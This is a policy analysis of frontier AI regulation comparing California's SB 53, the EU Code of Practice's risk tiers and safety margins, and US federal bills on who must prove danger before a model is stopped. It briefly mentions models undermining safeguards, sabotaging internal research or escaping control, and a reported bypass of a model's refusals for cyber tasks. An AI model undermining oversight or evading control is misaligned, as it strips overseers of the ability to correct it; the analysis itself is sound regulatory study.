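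One argument is that smaller incidents usually come before larger ones, as Caputo and colleagues expect with AI-enabled attacks. But governments can count these incidents only if someone is required to report them. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including model registration, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Such rules are far less burdensome than a ban on release, and much of what they require would be useful even if the most serious risks turned out to be small.

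Both sides now nearly agree on this first step. SB 53 requires several of these measures, and Newsom signed it after vetoing the stricter bill. The two sides still disagree about what should follow if the evidence points to serious risk. SB 53 has the state collect incident reports and recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, but no clause makes developers' duties stricter after several serious incidents. The legislature would have to pass another bill to do that, and opponents could again argue that the evidence was not yet strong enough.

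## The EU Code of Practice: acceptance criteria and safety margins

California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow whatever framework it has written. The European Union also lets developers write most of their own standard, but it expects them to conclude that a model's risk is acceptable before they go ahead, and to send their reasons to a regulator.

### What the Act and the Code require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, where a provider is roughly a developer that puts a model on the EU market. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the article's four duties. Providers must test their models to find and reduce systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models secure. None of these duties specifies what level of risk is too high or when a provider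 must hold a model back.

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which fills in the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, appeared in July 2025. A provider that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

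Before putting a model on the market, a signatory works through four steps.

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The provider must also look for others and write scenarios of how each could cause harm.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
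3. It compares the results with acceptance criteria that it has set in advance.
4. It goes ahead if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards and starts again.

The compulsory list includes manipulation, which company frameworks could leave out because it was hard to understand or measure. Signatories must assess it no matter how immature the tests are.

### Tiers that the provider defines

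Commitment 4 of the Code contains the acceptance criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do. It may also base them on estimates of risk or evidence of how the model tends to behave. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues had recommended, and one of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the drafting group.

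The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, gives an example of a tier. A model would reach this tier if it could completely automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced, state-level organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. The example is meant only to illustrate the structure. A provider would still have to choose a test and decide what score on it counts as "completely automate".

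At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so a provider whose models keep improving has to keep defining new tiers. The Code does not specify how far above the current level the next tier may be. One provider might place it just above its current model and another far above, and the two could treat identical models differently. The second draft had called for a fixed scale, comparable across companies. The third draft dropped it because it contradicted providers' freedom to define their own tiers.

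The provider must also explain how its tiers ensure that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. This partly answers a question that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* left open, because one unacceptable risk is enough to stop the model. The overall judgement can be stricter than the judgements of individual risks. If a provider accepted a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 for each of the four compulsory risks, the total could be as high as 4 in 10,000, and the provider would have to justify that figure too. The Code gives no method for combining the risks, and most providers will probably do it in words.

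### What the safety margin must cover

A provider may not simply compare its estimate with the edge of a tier. It must leave a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and that allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

- the danger may grow after the assessment, for example because the model's capabilities improve;
- the assessment may be wrong, because the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before;
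- the safeguards may fail, because somebody gets around them or switches them off, or because the model undermines them.

The Code sets no confidence level, so the required confidence depends on the safety margin. The margin must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, but this definition doesn't indicate how wide the margin should be.

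Suppose two providers test their models on the same set of simulated attacks on company networks, and both start their next cyber tier at a score of 50%. Both models score 38%. The evidence about the two models differs, even though their scores make them look equally safe.

| Allowance, in percentage points | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation in the score | 2 (about 1,600 separate attempts) | 5 (about 250 separate attempts) |
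| Ability that the testers may have missed | 3 (its past tests came close to what users later achieved) | 10 (its past tests fell well short) |
| Improvement expected after release | 4 | 4 |
| Safety margin | 9 | 19 |
| Score to compare with the tier | 47% | 57% |

Provider A can treat its model as below the tier, but Provider B, with the same measured score, has to treat its model as having reached the tier and apply all the safeguards it has promised for that level. If those safeguards are expensive or drive away customers, B has a good reason to pay for better tests. The margin therefore makes weak evidence costly to the provider, as long as the provider estimates its own errors honestly.

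Provider B would be wrong to combine its three errors as if they were independent and random, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Two of the three allowances are for things that push the true figure upwards, and errors in the same direction do not cancel out. Provider B might argue for this method because the three errors are unlikely to reach their maximum together. Its margin would then shrink to about 12 points, and the model would fall just below the tier, at 49.9%. The Code does not mention this problem, so a reviewer would have to catch it.

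The example also leaves out severity. The three kinds of uncertainty concern how wrong the provider could be, and only the phrase "appropriate for the systemic risk" suggests that a worse harm calls for a wider margin. A provider that used the same 9-point margin for mass-casualty weapons and for moderate financial crime would have accounted for every uncertainty on the list. One could fairly argue that the margin was not appropriate, but the provider could also argue that it was.

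### When the risk is not acceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a provider will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The wording puts the burden of proof on the provider, which must not go ahead if the evidence is inconclusive. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments' promise to stop.

If the risks are not acceptable, the provider has to keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". It then adds safeguards and repeats the whole assessment. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Provider A, at 47%, would therefore have to act before reaching the tier if it was planning an upgrade that would add five points.

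The rule is weaker before release. Measure 4.2 covers development and the provider's own use of the model, but the Code requires the full assessment only before the model goes on the market and again when certain changes occur. Until then, a provider can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, which do not have to meet the Code's standards of rigour. A worrying result may lead to a full assessment. A provider could still use a model in its own research for months after running only quick automated tests, which is a weakness if the main danger is that the model sabotages that research.

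### More evidence or more work

Many of the Code's requirements vary with risk, but most of these change how much work a provider must do, and only a few change how convincing the resulting evidence must be.

| Clause | What changes with the risk | Evidence or work |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality principle | Scrutiny, and especially the detail in documents and reports | Work |
| Background research and scenarios | How widely the provider searches and how many scenarios it writes | Work |
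| Light tests during development | Worrying results lead to a broader or deeper assessment | Work, though it usually produces more evidence |
| Time for testing | Whatever suits the risk and the method (20 working days for most) | Work |
| Bringing out the model's abilities | Testers must at least match the skill of the likely attackers | Evidence |
| Tests of safeguards | Depth rises with how far the provider relies on the safeguards | Evidence |
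| Outside evaluators | Required unless the model is similar to a safe one or nobody qualified is available | Evidence, but all or nothing |
| Safety margin | Width | Evidence |
| Six-monthly report updates | Required for a provider's most capable models, with some exceptions | Work |
| Models similar to a safe one | Fewer outside tests, updates and publications | Both fall |

The Code holds full evaluations to the same standard of rigour whether the risk is a pathogen or a propaganda campaign. Results must be valid within the test, valid outside it, and reproducible.

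The clause on safeguards is the best of these. The more a provider relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them, including against people trying to break them. This requirement makes part of the self-tightening effect that Bengio et al. described in *Science* into a rule. The clause has the same limitation, since the depth of testing does not depend on how many people an attack could kill.

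Outside evaluators make the evidence more independent. If a provider looks early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one, it may proceed without one, but it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The sensible way to do that is to widen the safety margin.

Another clause raises the requirement as knowledge improves. Evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond what providers generally accept as best practice. If someone publishes a much better test for cyber abilities that undermines a provider's case for release, the provider must update its report. California's lawmakers removed a comparable clause from SB 1047 in June 2024.

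The Code also reduces some duties for companies below a certain size. A small company may give less detail in its report even if its model is dangerous, so this reduction depends on the provider's resources rather than on the risk.

### Models similar to one already judged safe

A provider can avoid outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the provider must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The provider may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk.

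This saves a lot of unnecessary work, since a company may release many small variations on one model. But any model on the market before the chapter came out can serve as a reference without going through the Code's assessment, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This treats a lack of known problems as evidence of safety, which is a lower standard than the Code sets for new models.

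Small differences can also add up over successive comparisons. A model that passes as similar still goes through the provider's own assessment, and can then become the reference for the next one. If each model were 2% more capable than the last, the tenth successor would be about 22% more capable than the original, with no outside evaluation along the way. Comparing every model with the first reference would prevent this, but the Code does not require it.

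The third draft added a narrower version of the exemption, which covered models derived directly from a safe one. The drafters warned that defining similar models too broadly could open "a big loop-hole" and asked readers for critical comments. The final text requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model.

### How the words on sufficiency changed

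The March 2025 draft used that same phrase for the main safety margin. In July it survived only in the exemption.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | "sufficiently wide", and in numbers where possible | "appropriate for the systemic risk" |
| Reasons for release | A clear chain of reasoning that gives "sufficient justification" | "a detailed justification" |
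| Risk tiers | At least one that the provider considers unacceptable | At least one that the model has not reached |
| Quality of reported tests | Good enough for a major conference or a leading journal | Valid and reproducible |
| When simple tests are enough | When they rule a risk out "conclusively", for example "without reasonable doubt" | When a less advanced method rules it out "conclusively" |
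| Decision to proceed | The comparison with the criteria will "inform" it | Only if the risks are acceptable |

Most of the changes loosen the standard. A "sufficient" justification has to meet some standard, even an unstated one, but a detailed justification can still be wrong. The draft's "without reasonable doubt" was close to a standard of proof that courts already use, and the final text doesn't explain "conclusively" in that way. The change to the tiers probably matters more. The draft would have required a provider to name in advance a level of danger that it considered unacceptable, at least without adequate safeguards. The final text lets a provider keep adding tiers and describing the safeguards for each without ever naming such a level.

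The draft also tied the thoroughness of an assessment to both the level of risk and uncertainty, so a poorly understood model would have needed more scrutiny than a familiar one. The final principle mentions only the level of risk, although the safety margin still accounts for uncertainty. But the final text is much firmer on the decision to proceed, the clause that matters most when a provider is tempted to release a doubtful model.

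The drafters explained many of their earlier changes. Between the second and third drafts, they dropped numerical performance targets, largely because companies could meet the numbers without improving safety. One target had measured the engineering hours spent bringing out a model's abilities. The drafters thought it did not suit many providers and would not have been sufficient. They allowed safety margins to be stated in words because the practice of setting margins was still developing. The chairs explained the final text more generally, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter. They wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and called the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

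Outside reactions on this subject were mostly favourable. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, welcomed the draft's acceptance criteria and scientific approach to evidence, but objected to two of the categories of systemic risk and to weaker transparency duties. CSET considers the final chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, predicted that it would push companies towards safer practices. The praise is fair as a comparison with what companies did before, and one can agree with it and still think the wording on sufficiency got weaker.

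### The provider decides first, then the AI Office

Under the Code, the provider sets the tiers, runs most of the tests, chooses the margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence that decision, but it does not need anyone's permission. The third draft's notes explain that the disclosure is meant to provide transparency about outside input and "by default its absence".

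The provider must justify its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also give details of the margins and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Provider A might write that its justification no longer holds if anyone gets the model to score above 47%. This is useful because the AI Office can check it later without redoing the whole assessment.

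The provider must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the provider acts in good faith and sends an interim version. The AI Office may therefore not start reading until the day the model is released. The report includes at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. It should usually do so, because if a software bug had spoiled one result in ten, five samples would miss it about 59% of the time.

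The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

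Before release, the provider must satisfy itself that the risk is acceptable. If the Commission wants additional safeguards against a systemic risk after release, the burden of proof is on the Commission, and its evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. Inconclusive evidence may not meet that test. The Commission can more easily act against a poor risk assessment, because a provider that tested badly or left no safety margin may have broken its duty to assess risk, even if no one can show that the model is dangerous.

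The AI Office also needs enough staff to read the reports closely. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. They warned that the Act's compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. If ten providers each released three such models a year, 100 staff could spend more than three person-years on each report. With 300 models a year, they would have about four person-months for each. Reviewers with little time would find it harder to check a provider's claim about its safety margin, and cursory reviews would favour the providers that wrote the most confident reports.

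The AI Office receives reports from every signatory, so it can see whether one company's top tier would be another's middle tier. It could use this to restore some of the comparability that the drafters gave up. The public will see less, since signatories have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Other providers would learn a great deal about what "appropriate" means from a decision to accept a 9-point margin and reject a 4-point one, but only if the Commission published its reasons.

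## US federal bills: who must prove what before a model can be stopped

Under the EU Code, a developer must conclude that a model's risk is acceptable before releasing it, and the Commission needs a well-founded concern to demand more safeguards afterwards. The bills in the US Congress concentrate on the second stage and differ on what the government must show, and to whom, before it can stop a model. None had become law by the start of December 2026.

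### Tests without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, if the department asked, hand over their code, training data and weights. A developer that released such a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

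The bill would require demanding tests, with red teams as skilled and well resourced as real attackers, but it sets no result that a model must achieve. Nobody has to prove that a model is safe, and the government gains no power to stop a model even if it proves the model dangerous. If a red team got a complete nerve agent recipe out of a model, the department would put this in a formal report, and the developer, having taken part in the tests, could release the model the next day.

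This is defensible as a first step because, within about a year, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress. That system could include standards or licences, and the test results would help the department choose them. Until then, however, developers would be releasing models after tests that no model can fail. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026.

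### A shutdown with no published criteria

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used existing export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and users got Fable 5 back nineteen days after the order.

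The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same. No published rule specified which of these facts mattered, how strong the evidence of danger had to be, or what Anthropic had to show to get the order lifted. The Commerce Department negotiated the terms in private, so other companies could learn little from them.

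A Congressional Research Service report of 31 July listed more oversight, new legislation, and waiting for the courts as possible congressional responses to the Anthropic dispute, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. The Atlantic Council favours legislation because the next administration can easily undo an executive order.

The episode shows the alternative to these bills. The government can already stop some models, through a process that has no stated standard of evidence and is poorly suited to the problem. A bill that sets a standard would therefore restrain the government as well as the developer.

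### The FRONTIER Act's benefit test

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have checked every six months whether large developers were following their own safety plans. These duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft had the same weakness as California's SB 53, since under both a company could limit its obligations by promising little in its safety plan.

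The two then split up the draft and on 23 July introduced its safety provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer follows its own framework. For the very largest developers, the auditor also checks whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

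A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

This is close to the comparison behind the formula L/(L + B), written into law. A worked example shows how much it would permit.

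Suppose a model is expected to bring $40 billion in benefits a year, and the only catastrophe to consider is an engineered pandemic that kills 100,000 people. When assessing new safety rules, US agencies commonly value each death prevented at somewhat over $10 million. At $10 million per death, the pandemic would be a loss of $1 trillion. If the developer's safeguards leave a 3% chance of it each year, the expected annual loss is $30 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the mitigation is acceptable. The model would fail only if the chance exceeded 4%.

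That limit is very high. The loosest limit in the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite was 1 in a million a year, for an accident that kills just 1,000 people. In the same accounting, an accident that kills 1,000 people costs $10 billion, so the model would pass even if it were certain to cause one every year.

The drafters almost certainly did not want that, and the definition does not require it. "Outweigh" need not mean a sum in dollars, and a reviewer could give large disasters extra weight, as the Dutch nuclear rule does. But a reviewer who simply added up the dollars would also be following the definition.

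### What the definition leaves open

The answer changes a great deal with whose benefits one counts. With the same pandemic and invented but plausible figures:

| Benefits counted | Yearly value | Highest yearly chance of the pandemic that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, worldwide | $40 billion | 4% |
| Americans' only | $15 billion | 1.5% |
| Only the gain over models already on sale | $4 billion | 0.4% |
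| The developer's profit | $1 billion | 0.1% |

The third row is probably the best measure of what society would lose by holding the model back, but a reviewer who used it would also have to count only the risk the model adds. The bill doesn't specify which measure to use.

The required confidence level is also missing. Suppose a reviewer thinks the yearly chance of the pandemic is 3%, but sees a 30% possibility that it is 6%. The average is 3.9%, so the expected loss is $39 billion and the model passes. Yet there is a 30% possibility that the expected loss is $60 billion, well above the benefits. The word "ensure" suggests that the reviewer should be more than 70% sure that the benefits exceed the expected loss, but it does not indicate whether 95% would be enough.

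Someone also has to produce the estimates. The developer knows the most about its model's likely sales and uses, but it has good reason to be optimistic about both. "Anticipated" benefits are forecasts, and a forecast that a model will help cure a disease is hard to refute before release.

The comparison also includes all benefits, however small and scattered, but harms only if they could meet the definition of catastrophic risk. If a model made ten thousand separate small frauds easier, the losses would not count unless they came from a single qualifying incident.

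How much the demand tightens as models become more capable depends on their benefits as well as their potential harms. If the next model could help cause a pandemic that kills a million people, and its benefits stay at $40 billion, the highest acceptable chance of its doing so falls from 4% to 0.4%. If its benefits also rise tenfold, the limit stays at 4%. A developer that expects enormous benefits from its most capable models could therefore argue that they need no stricter safeguards than today's.

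The test also lets a developer pass without taking further reasonable precautions. In the first example, where the expected loss is $30 billion, another safeguard might remove most of that loss for $1 billion. The British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" would require that safeguard, but the developer already passes under the FRONTIER Act's definition without it. A simple fix would be to require both that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk and that no reasonable further precaution would reduce the risk at proportionate cost.

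Weighing benefits against risks has an advantage over the vaguer wording in other texts. A reviewer who passes a model must be able to name the benefits and the risk, which others can then challenge. The comparison also addresses the complaint that safety rules ignore what people lose when a useful model is delayed.

### Verifiers who report but cannot refuse

A developer counts as very large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must then hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The duties in the bill's text depend on computing power, revenue and spending, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes them as depending on what a system can do. A company with $4 billion in revenue over three years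 would not need a licensed verifier, however dangerous its model was.

The verifier decides how often to report based on how severe the risks are and how they are changing, but it must report at least every six months. Its reports cover both the models the company sells and those it uses only internally. The steps after each report have short deadlines.

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
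2. Within 14 days, the developer describes what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of getting the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If a verifier concludes that new information or a new ability in a model undermines an earlier finding, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

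This is much closer oversight than an annual audit, but the developer doesn't need a verifier's approval to release a model. It could release one the day after a report, when the next regular assessment might be almost six months away.

Suppose a verifier finds that the filters on a model with biological capabilities fail too often, and recommends that the developer restrict access. The developer replies that it will improve the filters in its next version, which the verifier calls inadequate. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the reports, but none for falling short of the acceptable level. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap. Until then, the main pressure on the developer is publicity.

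Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, noticed the same problem. It praised the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard and for letting verifiers improve their methods instead of writing a fixed test into law. It also asked Congress to let the government push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

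The bill deals with the pace of AI best through its licensing rules. An applicant for a verifier's licence must explain how its methods will keep up with changes in how developers build models, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. A verifier also loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out not to meet the standard, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a reason to report doubts, which partly offsets the temptation to please the client. The evidence should therefore improve over time without a new Act of Congress.

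Other clauses work against this. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law will not cover those models. The first assessments would also come slowly, because the Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers then have a year after the first verifier with spare capacity gets its licence.

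### Who bears the burden in an emergency

If a verifier decides that a model falls short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and can also act without a referral.

A provisional order comes first. It needs only a preliminary determination, takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless there is no time. The developer can then ask for a hearing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at that hearing, and the bill requires the Secretary to demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. A final order needs a written finding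 and lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

The burden of proof falls on the government. A nuclear regulator that shuts a plant can wait for the operator to show that restarting is safe. The Commerce Secretary, by contrast, would have to justify the shutdown again every three months, or the developer could switch the model back on.

The standard of proof is fairly low, however. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but a judge might borrow the meaning from federal procurement, where agencies use the phrase when they suspend a contractor. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened, which is well short of "more likely than not".

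The Secretary also has less to prove than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the risk must be present or impending, but the catastrophe can be some way off. Suppose the evidence shows a 20% chance that a model now on sale can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The Secretary doesn't have to show that an attack is coming, or even that the model probably has the ability. He could argue that a 20% chance is itself a foreseeable and material risk that exists today. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court would have to decide.

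Until there is a final order, a developer can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds, and an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct the hearing. A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges ask whether the Secretary considered the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation, and they must uphold a reasonable order even if they would have decided differently. This in effect moves the burden back to the developer. However, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges decide for themselves what a statute's words mean, which would include "imminent".

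The bill contains several other standards of evidence for different purposes.

| Question | Who has to show it | How strong the showing must be |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer report a safety incident? | Nobody; the duty begins by itself | The developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one occurred |
| Are the precautions acceptable? | The verifier assesses them | "Adequate to ensure" that benefits outweigh risk |
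| Can a provisional order begin? | The Secretary | A preliminary determination |
| Can the order survive a hearing? | The Secretary | "Adequate evidence" |
| Should a court set aside a final order? | The developer | The order was arbitrary, capricious or unlawful |
| Is a verifier liable for deaths or serious injuries? | The injured person or a representative | "Clear and convincing evidence" of wilful misconduct |

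"Clear and convincing" is the strictest of these, between the ordinary civil standard and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Victims suing a verifier have to meet it. Even then, a verifier that followed its duties and the government's rules cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few organisations might take on the work, since one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection leaves losing a licence as almost the only penalty for careless verification.

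The emergency power does not include the benefit test. A model's mitigation could be acceptable because its benefits are huge, yet the model could still present a material risk that justifies an order. Conversely, a model whose risks outweigh its benefits could stay on sale because nobody can show that the risk is present or impending. The sponsors may have meant the two tests to serve different purposes, but Fathom wants more powers to cover the gap between them.

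The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could not use export controls for that again. In a case like Fable 5, a company in Anthropic's position would get a hearing, and the government would have to publish its reasons in any final order, subject to redactions. The defence that rival models can do the same might not help the company much. The bill excludes risks from information that is available elsewhere, but it does not count another AI model as "elsewhere".

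A 2026 Los Angeles Times commentary, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, calls the bill the strongest federal regulation proposed so far but says it probably wouldn't fully satisfy either safety advocates or large companies. It quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville professor who studies AI safety, calling the bill a "positive step".

### Anthropic's draft: asking a judge

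Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, is dated 29 September 2026, and Politico published it on 16 October. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on outside evaluators, safety frameworks and reports to the Commerce Department. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

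An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it. Such a risk is a foreseeable and imminent danger that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. However sure the department was of the danger, it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to stop the model, and no other agency could intervene.

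Having to go to a judge first changes who wins when the evidence is mixed. Suppose the department's scientists estimate a 30% chance that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen that would kill thousands, and the company's scientists estimate 5%. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's order takes effect at once, and a court later asks only whether the reasoning was rational. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until a judge acts, and the judge has to choose between two sets of experts. The ruling then depends on whether the standard of proof applies to the harm or to the risk of it. At 30%, a judge who wanted proof that the model probably has the ability would refuse to stop it, while one who wanted proof of a serious risk might agree.

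Having a judge decide protects against real abuses. If a model earns $100 million a day, a mistaken ten-day suspension costs its developer $1 billion in sales, as much as the damage threshold. After Fable 5, Anthropic has good reason to distrust orders that arrive with ninety minutes' notice. But a court can do nothing for people who die while it hears the evidence, whereas it could, at least in principle, compensate a company for lost sales. Congress could address both concerns by letting the department suspend a model for a few days while a judge considers the case.

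The thresholds attracted the most public criticism. Mother Jones objected in *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) that the government could do nothing about a model that might kill only a few people, or that helped people commit fraud. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that Congress should act on. Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed came close to causing $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

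Critics can take that last observation as proof that the power would never be used in time, while supporters can take it as a sign that the power is reserved for disasters and ordinary laws cover the rest. The criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures. Business Today notes that the draft's wording mirrors California's.

A better objection is that the figures measure only the size of the harm. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to kill 60 people meets the threshold, while one that will almost certainly help to kill 40 does not. A threshold for such a drastic power should probably combine size and likelihood. The word "imminent" makes this worse, since a government would struggle to show that an attack is imminent before identifying an attacker.

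Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. This looks right as a description of the government's options, since in June the Commerce Department acted within hours and without a judge, which the draft would forbid. Whether forbidding this is a fault depends on how much one trusts officials to use a power that has no criteria.

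Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the aim was to let the department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". This test is broader than an imminent risk of 50 casualties, because a model could lack sufficient safeguards for months before an attack was imminent.

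Cimino also wrote that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that the company would revise its wording on this. Mowshowitz answered that the bill did not set such a standard, and that a company circulating a bill shows what it would settle for. On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported the promised revision in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In early November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft.

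### A duty of care in the Senate

Senators were negotiating a third approach in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The talks involved Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were considering a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test products.

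This would put more of the burden on developers than either House text or Anthropic's draft does. A company that could produce no test records would be in trouble even if the government had found no danger. But the duty would apply only when the Secretary asked, so a developer might release a model without showing anyone anything. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The final version of California's SB 1047 used a similar standard of reasonable care, but it listed what a court should consider.

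The negotiators had not settled how the power to stop a model would work either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block models and would override state laws. Reuters reported that the senators were debating a role for federal courts, and that companies could challenge a decision to block a model. If the government must go to court first, it carries the burden of proof, as in Anthropic's draft. If the government can block a model first and the company must sue, the arrangement is closer to the FRONTIER Act, and it matters much more whether the company can show that it took reasonable steps.

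On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and that independent audits be mandatory. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also asked Congress to let states go further. An undefined duty of care might not satisfy the request for government standards, because companies' existing practices tend to determine what counts as reasonable care.

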